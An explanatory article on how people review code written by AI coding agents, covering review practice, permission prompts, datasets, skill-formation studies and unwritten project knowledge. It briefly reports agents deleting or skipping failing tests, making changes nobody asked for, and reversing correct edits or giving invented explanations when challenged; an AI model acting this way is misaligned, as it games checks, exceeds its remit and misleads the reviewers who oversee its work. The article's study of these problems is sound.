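# Reviewing code written by AI coding agents

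## What does a person do when reviewing an agent's change?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it becomes part of the shared code. Michael Fagan, an engineer at IBM, set out the first formal version in 1976, in which a group met and went through the code line by line. Most teams now use a lighter process. The author submits a pull request, which is a proposed change with a short description. A colleague reads it on screen, comments on particular lines, and then approves it or asks for more work. The colleague mostly looks at the diff, a line-by-line display of what the change adds and removes. After approval, someone merges the pull request into the shared code.

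The author of a code change used to be a person, but is increasingly a coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs commands and tests, and proposes finished changes with little step-by-step direction. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a loop. A program sends the task to a language model. If the model's reply calls a tool, such as a file search or a compiler, the program runs it, sometimes after asking the user, and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until the model's reply marks the task as finished.

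Robbes and colleagues estimated that 15 to 20% of projects on GitHub, the most widely used site for sharing and reviewing code, had adopted coding agents to some extent by late 2025. They based this on the traces that agents leave on the site. The estimate doesn't measure how much code agents write, because people may still write most of the code in a project that has adopted an agent. At the high end, the share of code written by AI has reached about 90% at one company.

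### What review is for

For *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) observed, interviewed and surveyed Microsoft developers who used the lighter kind of review. The study predates coding agents by more than a decade, so it shows what people wanted from review when humans both wrote and reviewed the code.

Bacchelli and Bird asked 873 programmers and testers to rank their reasons for reviewing code. Finding defects ranked first for 44% of them, improving the code (making it more readable or consistent, or removing dead parts) for 39%, and finding a better solution for 17%. Fewer gave first place to team awareness of changes (9%), knowledge transfer (8%) or shared code ownership (6%). These shares add up to more than 100%, so some respondents must have ranked several reasons first. Knowledge transfer was more prominent in the interviews, where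 all but one of the 17 interviewees brought it up although the interview guide had no question about it.

Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 code review comments from Microsoft and found that 29% proposed code improvements and only 14% concerned defects. Of the 78 defect comments, 65 dealt with logic errors, mostly simple ones such as a wrong condition. These counts don't measure how many defects the reviewers missed, but they suggest that review caught fewer bugs than people expected, and seldom deep ones. Much of the remaining benefit came from a second person getting to know the code. When an agent writes the change, no colleague has learned anything by writing it, and the reviewer may be the first person to find out how it works.

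### One task, from request to merge

In an invented example, a company's billing program exports each month's invoices to a file, and a customer complains that most invoices from the last day of the month are missing. A developer gives the complaint to an agent.

How developers give an agent a task depends on the product. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes how a maintainer assigns GitHub Copilot an issue (a written bug report or request on GitHub) and the agent opens a pull request by itself. Devin takes tasks through the chat program Slack or a web page. Developers start OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Claude Code directly, from a terminal, an editor or another program. Suppose this developer uses Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, in a terminal.

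The agent first searches the code for the export function. If the developer has switched on plan mode, it then presents a plan to correct the date comparison and add a test with an invoice from the afternoon of the 31st. According to Anthropic's documentation, the developer can approve the plan and let the agent carry on alone, approve it but review each edit, or keep the agent planning and tell it what to change. They can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. In most sessions, the agent cannot edit the source code until the developer has approved the plan.

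Planning is optional, and many people would leave it out for a task this small. xAI's *Plan Mode*, the documentation for a competing agent, recommends planning for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, and skipping it for renames and obvious bug fixes.

Once the agent starts work, the developer may see permission prompts, each a request to approve a single command or edit. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the program stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Fixing the invoice bug might involve three prompts, one for the edit to the export file, one for the edit to the test file and one for the command that runs the tests. Many users no longer see these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August new sessions on several of the company's plans would start in a mode where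 a second model checks the actions in the user's place and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. Recent versions start interactive sessions in this mode on every plan. Claude Code also has a middle setting, in which the agent edits files freely and the developer reads the diff afterwards.

When the agent has finished, the heart of the diff is two lines long:

```
- if invoice.created_at <= last_day_of_month:
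+ if invoice.created_at < first_day_of_next_month:
```

The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign the new one. The old comparison set the cutoff at midnight at the start of the last day, so an invoice from two in the afternoon on the 31st counted as too late. The new comparison accepts everything up to the start of the next month. The added test appears below these lines. The developer reads the whole diff, is satisfied, and has the agent open a pull request.

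The next step is the automated checks, which are the tests and other programs that run on a pull request before anyone merges it (often called continuous integration, or CI). These usually start on their own, but GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor, so a person has to click a button before the checks run on its changes. The click is required because the checks may have access to secret keys. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that removes the click, for projects that accept the risk in return for faster test results.

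According to GitHub's guide to reviewing AI-generated code, a reviewer should start with tests and automatic analysis, then ask whether the code solves the right problem, follows the project's conventions and is readable. The reviewer should also check that any new package the code relies on exists and is still actively maintained. The guide also warns of a problem specific to agents, which sometimes delete or skip a failing test instead of fixing the fault behind it.

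The invoice change has none of these problems. But the colleague remembers that the program stores times in UTC, while a customer's month ends at local midnight, and asks about this in a comment. The agent adds a time-zone conversion and a second test. The colleague reads the addition, approves, and merges. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) shows a real exchange of this kind, in which a human reviewer comments on a pull request from Copilot and the agent replies and makes a further edit. Not every agent covered in the paper could respond to review comments.

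### Plans, prompts and diffs

People review an agent's plan, its individual actions and its finished code. Approving a plan means agreeing to an approach before any code exists. When a permission prompt appears, the person considers whether the command could do harm, such as deleting something or sending data somewhere it shouldn't go. How risky a command is doesn't show whether the fix is good. A person can judge whether the code is correct, and whether the team wants to maintain it, only by reading the diff, usually with some of the surrounding code.

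Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans they see. The company published both numbers to support a product change that removes most prompts, and outsiders cannot check them. Still, a gap of that size is easy to believe. Most prompts concern routine commands, while rejecting a plan means asking the agent to keep planning, which takes little effort and may only be a request for one correction.

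Neither number measures how people review diffs, and an approval rate means little without knowing what people were approving. Someone who approves every prompt may still send back half of the pull requests they review, or none of them. Studies of pull requests mostly count how many are merged, which is different again, since a pull request can fail because the project lost interest or somebody else fixed the bug first.

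### The user and the colleague

Two people read the code in the example. The developer who asked for the change (the agent's user) knew what they wanted, may have seen the plan, and could watch the agent work, but they also wanted the job done. The colleague had only the description and the diff of the finished change, and had no stake in the agent's approach. That distance makes it easier to notice a forgotten time zone, but it also leaves the colleague with more to work out.

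The person who requests a change from an agent may also be the one who reviews it. A developer working alone can request a change and merge it, with or without reading it. For teams that require approvals, GitHub lets whoever asked Copilot for a pull request approve it, but does not count that approval toward the required number, so someone else must approve it too.

Such a rule depends on knowing who asked for the change. Copilot and Devin have their own bot accounts, but *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) points out that a pull request from Codex, Cursor or Claude Code appears under the name of the developer who started the agent. GitHub then shows that developer as the author of code they may never have read.

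The second reader may not be a person either. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (September 2026) announced an option, off by default, that lets Copilot's automatic reviewer submit approvals that count toward the required number. Where a project turns it on, a required approval may not have come from a person.

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report that the developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. The comparable figure for human-written ones is 21.5%. They caution that the rate of independent review for agents' pull requests depends on how one classifies that developer. It is higher than the human rate if the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and lower if the developer counts as the author.

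### AIDev, the dataset behind many of the studies

Many studies of agents' pull requests use the same public collection, AIDev, which Li, Zhang and Hassan assembled at Queen's University in Canada. Its current version, which ends on 1 August 2025, lists 932,791 pull requests from five agents (Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) in 116,211 repositories, each of which holds one project's code. For most pull requests, it has only basic facts such as title, author, dates and outcome. Studies of reviewing mostly use a smaller part that also includes the diffs, reviews, comments and a timeline of events. This part covers 33,596 pull requests, dated 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like.

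Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) found the pull requests for *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* by searching GitHub for marks that agents leave: the name of a bot account, a branch name that begins with "codex/", or a line that credits Claude as co-author. The search misses an agent's work when a developer removes the mark or copies the work into their own pull request. Robbes and colleagues warn that data on agents from public traces is always partial.

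The mix of agents is also uneven. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* counts 21,799 pull requests from Codex and 459 from Claude Code among the 33,596 in the detailed part, so an average over the whole set mostly reflects Codex. Only 6,618 human-written pull requests are available for comparison, and they came without detailed commit data. Pham and Ghaleb (2026) had to collect that data themselves for *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*.

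AIDev contains less evidence of reviewing than its size suggests. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, 24.2% of the pull requests in the detailed part of the dataset received a formal review, and 39.7% received a review or comment from any account other than the author's. The dataset doesn't record plans, permission prompts, or whether a developer read the diff in a terminal before the pull request existed.

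The other difficulty is the age of the data. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), from October, still draws its sample from AIDev, and its stated scope excludes private and legacy code. Agents have changed since the summer of 2025. Agarwal and colleagues followed a different set of repositories over time and found that reviewing habits also changed markedly between mid-2025 and early 2026.

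Agarwal and colleagues note that, even for the period AIDev covers, researchers using the dataset have found opposite results on whether agents' changes are larger or smaller than people's, and on whether projects accept them more or less often, depending on which agents, repositories and thresholds they chose.

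## How does supervising a change differ from writing it?

Someone who fixes a bug by hand learns a good deal that never appears in the diff. Take the invoice export again, which left out most invoices from the last day of the month. A programmer fixing it without an agent has to read the export code and run it on a few sample invoices until they find the wrong cutoff. They then have to choose between several repairs. Moving the cutoff to 23:59:59 is quick but can still lose an invoice from the final second. Comparing only the dates would work, and so would accepting everything before the first of the next month. While choosing, the programmer may wonder which time zone the timestamps use, and either look it up or remember that they haven't checked. By the end, they know why the fix looks the way it does and which part to worry about.

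A person supervising an agent starts with two changed lines and a new test. They have to work out what the lines do, infer what problem the lines would solve, and compare that with the problem the customer reported. The diff doesn't show rejected alternatives, so the reviewer has to think of them unprompted. It also doesn't show which parts are less certain, and nothing in it pointed to the time-zone mistake that the colleague caught.

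The agent may well have tried and dropped other fixes, and its session record may show this. But only the person who ran the agent has that record, unless they share it.

Judging a change can be easier than writing one, because checking an answer often takes less time than finding it, and a fresh reader may notice something the author has stopped seeing. But a reviewer can also approve finished code with passing tests with almost no work and without understanding it. Someone writing the code has to understand at least part of the problem, because wrong code tends to fail while they are working on it.

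### Naur: the program as a theory

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the programmer's understanding, and that the code is secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person with a theory can do something and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can explain what each part corresponds to in the world and why it is written as it is. They can also see how a request for new behavior fits the existing design.

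In Naur's first example, a team he called group A had written a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. Group B had the annotated code, full documentation and advice from group A, and it submitted its designs to group A for review. In several major cases, group B's designs did not use facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length, and instead added patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. Members of group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

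His second example is a monitoring system for factories, of about 200,000 lines. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it for years. They relied on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. Other groups had the documentation but regularly got stuck.

From cases like these, Naur concluded that programmers can usually make a given modification in many ways that all produce correct behavior. Some fit the theory of the program and others are patches stuck onto it, and only someone who has the theory can tell which is which. He also held that nobody can write the theory down completely. Using it depends on seeing that a new demand resembles something the program already does, and he thought people couldn't reduce such resemblances to criteria, just as they couldn't reduce the taste of wine to criteria. A program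 therefore dies, in his terms, when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it still runs.

Most tests check behavior, so the reviewer of an agent's change has to judge whether it fits the design or merely works. Naur's point about cost may matter even more. He argued that people expect modifications to be cheap because text is easy to edit, and that this makes sense only if editing text is the main cost. Agents have made producing the text much cheaper. If Naur was right, understanding the change costs more than producing the text, and the people who approve it still have to understand it.

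Naur's claim that a theory can exist only in human minds is harder to apply to AI agents. His evidence is a couple of cases he knew first-hand or heard about from people involved. His argument is also about rules and documents, and a language model is not obviously either. An agent can explain code it has just read, which is part of having a theory under Ryle's definition, but it is less clear whether the agent can defend the explanation when someone objects. Even if the agent had the theory, the people responsible for the program might not.

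Naur also warned that a team that rebuilds a theory from the text may end up with a different theory from the authors'. A reviewer who infers the purpose of a diff runs the same risk, but if a colleague wrote the change, the reviewer can ask them whether the inference is right.

### Bainbridge: the ironies of automation

While Naur described what people gain by writing a program, *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, describes what they lose when a machine takes over their work and they stay on to watch it. Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they could not automate. In practice, the operator has to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Both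 tasks need abilities that people lose, or never gain, when the machine does the everyday work.

One of these is knowledge of how the process behaves. People build this knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, and they can recall it quickly only if they use it often. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Another is a sense of what the process is currently doing. Manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to step in suddenly when the automation fails has not had this preparation.

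A company that installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions, is setting what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The operator cannot follow all the decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

Code review is more forgiving than plant operation in that the reviewer has more time. An operator may have seconds or minutes to act, but a pull request can usually wait a day while the reviewer runs the change and reads the surrounding code. Bainbridge ended by noting that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. Her limit of about half an hour for effective attention applies to watching a display on which very little happens, whereas a diff gives the reviewer something to read.

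The operator's impossible task applies in part to code review. A reviewer who could not have written the agent's intricate algorithm is in much the same position as the operator. But reviewers also decide whether the team wants the change at all, and for that decision they may know things the agent doesn't, such as an unwritten promise to a customer.

Bainbridge's point about learning through use seems to me the part of her work that best fits reviewing agents' code. A senior developer who reviews agents' changes today probably learned the program by working on it. Someone who joins the team next year and only reviews will have to learn it some other way. For plants, Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. She also wondered, based on research into memory, how much operators would learn from a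 display so clear that they never had to think about it.

### What developers read while an agent works

In early 2025, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues asked 19 Microsoft developers to fix open issues in projects they had already contributed to, using the agent in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (*Sharp Tools*, 2025). In sessions of about an hour each, the developers thought aloud as they worked through 33 issues with 269 prompts. The researchers classified the developers' actions from recordings of the sessions.

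Participants watched the agent live during 95% of the responses that changed code. They examined the diff after 67% of those responses, and the agent's explanation after 31%. In a questionnaire at the end, they ranked detailed explanations of changes as the least important of the agent's features.

The 67% doesn't measure the share of finished changes that somebody read. Participants used an average of 8.2 prompts per issue, so a developer could skip one diff and read the code after the next revision. The figure may be higher than it would be in ordinary work, because the participants knew researchers were watching. Most had never used Cursor or any other agent before, and all worked for a company that was promoting AI tools.

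Participants resolved 16 of 29 issues to their own satisfaction, not counting four they dropped for outside reasons. Those who broke an issue into steps and gave the agent one step at a time succeeded on 83% of their issues, versus 38% for those who handed over the whole description at once. Participants also did better on issues where they wrote some of the code themselves (11 of 14) than on those where they wrote none (5 of 15). Those who tested or debugged by hand did no better (53%) than those who didn't (60%).

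This is roughly what Naur would have predicted, since the people who helped build the solution did better than those who only checked it. But the developers chose how to work, so some may have written code by hand because they already understood the issue, and any method would look good on an easy issue. Kumar and colleagues ran no significance tests on these differences and cautioned against generalizing from so few cases.

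### Does reading an agent's code teach people how it works?

Randomized experiments avoid the problem of people choosing their own method. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers learn less about an unfamiliar tool when an AI helps them use it. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in a fellowship program there.

In one experiment, 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly tried Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, for the first time. After a short warm-up without AI, they had up to 35 minutes for two small programming tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant that saw their code and could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions covered debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library, but not writing code.

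The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary, although the summary's chart shows about 65% for the other group. The full paper reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or 15%, but also as 17%. The gap was statistically significant (p = 0.01) and fairly large, at 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

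The gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on code-reading questions, and for review this breakdown is more interesting than the average. Shen and Tamkin suggest, plausibly, that this is because both groups read similar code but the group without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them. The median participant in that group encountered three errors, compared with one in the AI group. The breakdown by question type was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the overall result.

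Some people who used the assistant did about as well as those without it. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how they had worked:

| What participants did with the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to check their own understanding | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
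| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The first row is the closest to a careful review of an agent's work, but it includes only two people. Participants also chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. The table suggests habits worth trying, but it can't show that they work.

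The trial has other limits. The assistant was a chatbot running GPT-4o, not a coding agent. Shen and Tamkin suspect that an agent would reduce learning further because people would spend less time formulating questions, but they did not test this. The blog post *Opinionated Read* objects that a quiz taken minutes after the task measures immediate recall, which may have little to do with lasting skill. Anthropic's summary calls the participants mostly junior, but the paper lists 29 of the 52 as having at least seven years of coding experience.

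Other experiments on AI and learning have had conflicting results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI, and most of the gain remained a week later. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI assistance harmed later performance. In both, participants who asked for explanations or hints did better than those who asked for finished answers. So how people use AI may matter more than whether they have it, though here too participants chose how to use it.

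Everyone in Shen and Tamkin's trial was new to the Trio library. Reviewers more often need to understand a particular piece of code than to learn a library, and *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of understanding with an actual coding agent. In the study, 54 computer science students built a tic-tac-toe variant as a web game. One group used an agent that proposed edits as diffs, which the students could accept or reject. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. None of the students knew they would be tested afterward.

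The agent group built a more accurate game in less time, but scored much lower on questions about their own code (a gap of more than 0.8 standard deviations). Within that group, the seven students who at some point accepted the agent's edits file by file averaged 78% on these questions, against 62% for the six who let edits through by sending the next prompt. Those seven had also started with better scores on a test of web programming, which may explain part of the difference. They still scored below the average of the group that wrote its own code.

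The agent group did worse on three of the four types of question. This is weaker evidence against review as a way of understanding code than it seems, because half of the questions tested what students remembered, such as which functions their code contained, and a reviewer can look that up. The agent group did not do worse on questions that showed a piece of code and asked what would happen if it changed, which are probably the closest of the four types to what reviewers do. When both groups then had to extend their games without the agent, they did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues think this is because the agent group had better code to start from but understood it less well, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

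In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported less control over the design of their code when they worked with AI, and said they more often lost track of what the code was supposed to do. They also reported writing about as much original code as before, so many of them were probably not handing whole tasks to an agent.

### An agent's change and a colleague's change

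A reviewer who knows the author can usually learn something from the style of a change, because clear names, sensible comments and consistent formatting take a person some effort and so suggest that the author was careful elsewhere too. An agent can produce all of these for code that solves the wrong problem. In the student experiment, chatbot users with stronger backgrounds built more accurate games, but nearly everyone who used the agent built a good one, so the quality of the game no longer showed who knew web programming. Comments did not seem to help either, as agent users whose code contained a larger share of them understood it slightly less well. With 27 people in that group, this is only a hint.

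The reviewer also has to be more careful with an agent's explanations than with a colleague's. A colleague who is asked why they chose a comparison can try to remember, though people sometimes invent reasons afterwards. An agent generates its explanation as new output, so a convincing reason may not be the one that led to the code. Some of the Microsoft developers got contradictory explanations of the same problem from the agent, and one complained: "If I say that 'your change is wrong', it will revert that change." Another got better results by asking open questions, such as whether a change could have negative consequences, and found unnecessary checks in the existing code this way. The model they used is now several generations old, and newer ones may be less likely to reverse a change when challenged, but a reviewer still has to compare the explanation with the code.

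Agents may also make changes that nobody requested. In the same study, the agent changed code after 38% of prompts that had not asked for code changes. Some of these changes were welcome, but the reviewer cannot assume that every line in a diff serves the stated purpose.

Reviewers have always judged code they did not write, so a good reviewer evidently doesn't need to be the author of the change. In Naur's example, group A had not written group B's patches but recognized the bad ones at once. Maintainers of open-source projects also accept changes from strangers whose care and competence they can't easily check.

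But group A knew what a good change to the compiler looked like because its members had written it. Reviewers on most teams have likewise spent much of their week writing code. They also reviewed changes that another person had thought through, so even after a superficial review, one person understood the code. With an agent, the reviewer may no longer write much code, and nobody may have thought the change through. If the developer who invoked the agent is the only reviewer and skims the change, it enters the program without anyone having worked out why it is right.

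No one knows how quickly reviewers would lose their judgement if they stopped writing code. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial took part for at most 75 minutes, and the students for about two hours. That is too short to show what happens to a developer who does little but review code for a year.

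## What does a reviewer know about the project that the agent cannot read?

The colleague who caught the time-zone mistake in the invoice export knew that the program stores times in UTC and that a customer's month ends at local midnight. The agent could have found the first fact in the code, but perhaps nobody had written down the second. Unwritten knowledge like this, which people on a project have from experience, is called tacit knowledge.

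The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term more strictly, for things people know but struggle to put into words. Zigler (2026), in *Mise en Place for Agentic Coding*, quotes his line that "we can know more than we can tell". Much of what software teams leave unwritten, however, is knowledge that someone could put in a sentence but nobody has. The table gives invented examples for the billing program.

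| What a reviewer may know | Example | Where an agent might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for past decisions | The program stores amounts in cents because rounding errors once produced wrong invoices | An old issue, if someone recorded the reason |
| Unwritten contracts between services | The payment service expects invoices in numerical order | The payment service's code, if the agent has access |
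| Constraints from customers or law | The company has promised a customer not to change the file format before January | A contract outside the repository |
| Plans about to change | The team will replace the whole export next month | Meeting notes, or nowhere |
| Who depends on what | The finance department's spreadsheet relies on the order of the columns | Probably nowhere |

### A clean change that breaks an unwritten rule

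A test compares a program's behavior with what the test's writer expected at the time. If nobody has written a test for a requirement, a change can violate it and still pass. Tests can also fail to match what the project needs now. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people from 12 organizations who build software engineering agents. One interviewee complained that people judge agents by existing tests because those tests are available, even when the standard is out of date or the agent has found a better solution.

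Suppose a support employee reports that the monthly export contains invoices for zero euros and asks the team to remove them. An agent finds the line that loads the invoices and adds a filter:

```
- invoices = load_invoices(month)
+ invoices = [i for i in load_invoices(month) if i.total != 0]
```

It also adds a test to check that a zero invoice no longer appears in the file. All the tests pass, and the diff is short and readable and does exactly what the employee asked for.

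The zero invoices are cancelled ones, which keep their invoice numbers. One customer loads the file into accounting software that rejects it if a number is missing. Four years ago, a programmer left the cancelled invoices in the export after a phone call with this customer, and never recorded why. If the team merges the agent's change, the customer's next import will fail.

To see the problem, a reviewer has to know that cancelled invoices have a total of zero, that a customer's software reads the file, and that this software needs every number. The agent could learn about the totals from the code, but not about the customer's software, which runs on somebody else's computers. A reviewer who remembers the phone call will spot the mistake in seconds, but an equally skilled one who never heard about it may well approve the change. The support employee probably just wanted a shorter list on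 the screen, so the team could hide the zero rows there and leave the file alone.

### PRAXIS: rules that agents miss in real code

*PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents fail on KoCo-Bench, a set of programming tasks from 25 projects in specialized fields such as reinforcement learning. The open-source agent OpenHands, running the model DeepSeek-V3.2, passed all the tests on 19.1% of the tasks. Giving it the source code of everything the correct solution relied on raised its success rate to roughly 23%. Adding summaries that the agent had written while exploring the code raised it only slightly more.

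In one task that the agent failed despite all this help, it had to write a function that sets up a document search engine. The engine turns each passage of text into a list of numbers, does the same to the user's query, and looks for passages whose numbers are close to the query's. In this project, the code that handles queries first puts each one into a fixed template. The passages have to go through the same template for their numbers to match the query's properly, but the agent converted them without it.

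It also missed the rule that the new function must register the code that calls the language model. Other parts of the program look up that code in a shared directory, and if it isn't registered there, they switch to a default model without giving an error message.

The agent's code ran without errors but failed every test, so good tests can catch this kind of mistake. In a project with weaker tests, the code would have made the search results worse without raising an error.

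From such failures, Jiang and colleagues derived three properties of tacit knowledge:

- It is latent. The rule appears neither in the task description nor in the code that the new function calls, and it usually comes to light only when someone writes the code and gets it wrong.
- It is dispersed. The registration rule, for example, concerns both the function that writes to the shared directory and the functions that read from it.
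- The agent does not recognize that it is missing. In the search engine task, the agent never looked for either rule, and its recorded reasoning showed no sign of doubt.

The agent's lack of doubt is the most troublesome of these for a reviewer, because the reviewer can't rely on the agent to point out the risky part of its own change.

Jiang and colleagues also claim, too strongly, that such knowledge "exists only in developers' minds". Nobody had stated the template rule, but a reader could infer it from the code that handles queries. Their own remedy relies on such inference to recover rules from existing code without asking any developer.

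The remedy, PRAXIS, makes an agent practice on the project's existing functions. The system deletes the body of a function, has the agent rewrite it, and runs both versions on the same inputs. If the results differ, the agent sees the difference and tries again, for up to three rounds. If it still fails, the system shows it the original. The agent then writes short notes on what it got wrong, each with a rule, when it applies, the evidence for it and a confidence score. PRAXIS attaches the notes to the functions they concern and to related functions. When an agent later searches, opens or edits that code, the notes appear automatically, so the agent doesn't have to know what to ask for.

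With PRAXIS, the agent solved 32.1% of the tasks, against 27.5% for the best competing system. The percentages fit a total of 131 tasks, which would make this 42 solved against 36. When the researchers skipped the practice and drew the notes directly from the source code, the success rate fell to 27.5%. The benefit varied a lot between models. With GPT-5.5 the success rate rose from 16.0% to 42.8%, but with Qwen3.6-Plus it rose only from 26.0% to 27.5%. In every case, more than half of the tasks still failed, so either the notes missed a good deal or the agents had other problems.

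Two engineers sorted a sample of 75 notes. About 35% were business rules, 24% were patterns for using the project's internal functions, 23% were contracts between components, and 15% were conventions for handling errors. No category covered customers' needs, future plans or the reasons behind a decision, which is unsurprising because the notes come from code.

### What developers know and when they say it

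Agent builders interviewed by Lyu and colleagues said that design reasons, historical constraints and project conventions often stayed in developers' heads, where PRAXIS cannot reach them. One interviewee said that he has to ask a developer why the code looks the way it does, "but the model has no way to ask". Better search doesn't help when the knowledge was never written down, and interviewees warned that giving an agent more of the repository could obscure the parts that matter.

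An agent can ask its user for information it lacks. Lyu and colleagues also surveyed 80 people who build agents, and 83.5% rated it effective to have agents pause and ask a person about gaps in their knowledge, though this is opinion rather than a measured result. The agent also has to notice the gap before it can ask, and in the search engine task the agent did not notice.

People who have the knowledge may not think of it in time either. In the study of Microsoft developers, Kumar and colleagues counted how often participants gave the agent expert knowledge, meaning things they knew from earlier work on the project that were not in the issue. Participants did so in 49% of prompts asking for a new change and 65% of prompts asking for a revision. Those who had recently done more work on the project did so more often, in 70% of prompts asking for code changes, compared with 48% for the others.

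Some developers may have held back information on purpose to see what the agent would do by itself. But people also often remember a rule only when they see something break it. If that explains part of the difference, reading the diff is one way to bring out unwritten knowledge, and a team that tries to write everything down in advance will miss some of it.

### Why projects reject agents' pull requests

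If missing project knowledge is a serious problem, it should show up in the changes that projects reject. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects between late February and the end of April 2025. It compared them with 567 that the same developers made in the same projects without the agent. Projects accepted 83.8% of the agent-assisted pull requests and 91.0% of the others, a statistically significant difference.

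Comparing the same developers removes differences between people, but not between tasks. The merged agent-assisted pull requests more often restructured code or added tests, so part of the gap may come from the kind of work developers gave the agent.

Watanabe and colleagues conclude that most rejections had to do with project context and not with flaws in the code. The evidence for this is thin. Of the 92 rejected pull requests, 59 were closed without any explanation, and one more had comments too ambiguous to classify. That leaves 32:

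| Reason for rejection | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| The project chose another solution | 11 |
| The pull request existed only to trigger automated checks | 5 |
| Too large to review | 3 |
| Obsolete | 3 |
| Poor design or needless complexity | 3 |
| No clear value, or outside the project's interests | 2 |
| Other reasons, such as inactivity, bugs or merge conflicts | 5 |

Only the five rejections for poor design, needless complexity, low value or lack of interest clearly depended on whether the change suited the project. One rejected pull request bypassed the project's mechanism for converting data into a form it can store. Another was technically correct but didn't address the parts of the program that were actually slow. Reviewers rejected a third by citing the project's policy document, which the agent or its user could have read.

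The 14 pull requests that became obsolete or lost out to another solution also involve context, but of a different sort. A maintainer may know that a colleague is already working on the same problem. But if the project changed direction after the agent had finished, more knowledge would not have helped.

Counting rejections also leaves out changes that someone repaired before merging. Developers revised 45.1% of the merged agent-assisted pull requests and 41.5% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. In one of these revisions, a developer made failed file operations stop the program with an error instead of giving a warning, because continuing could have left corrupted data. Making that choice requires knowing what else relies on the files.

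### Can a team write it down?

Once a reviewer has caught the mistake with the zero invoices, the team can record the rule in an instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent's software loads before work begins. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public repositories that had such a file by early 2026.

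Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether these files help on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written one. They ran four combinations of agent and model with the developers' file, with a file the agent had generated, and with no file. The developers' files improved the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could be due to chance (p = 0.21). Generated files did not help and raised costs by 20% or more. The agents generally followed the instructions, but overviews of the repository did not help them solve tasks.

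*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness, in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks from three projects. Khatri could rule out an effect larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points. He examined the failures and attributed them to a lack of skill in designing features, choosing patterns and connecting the parts correctly, not to missing knowledge that a file could have supplied.

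This is the best evidence against the view that a lack of tacit knowledge is what holds agents back. It conflicts with Jiang and colleagues' diagnosis, though perhaps less than it seems, because researchers might classify the same error differently. If an agent connects the parts incorrectly by not registering its code in a shared directory, one researcher might call this a lack of skill and another a missing rule.

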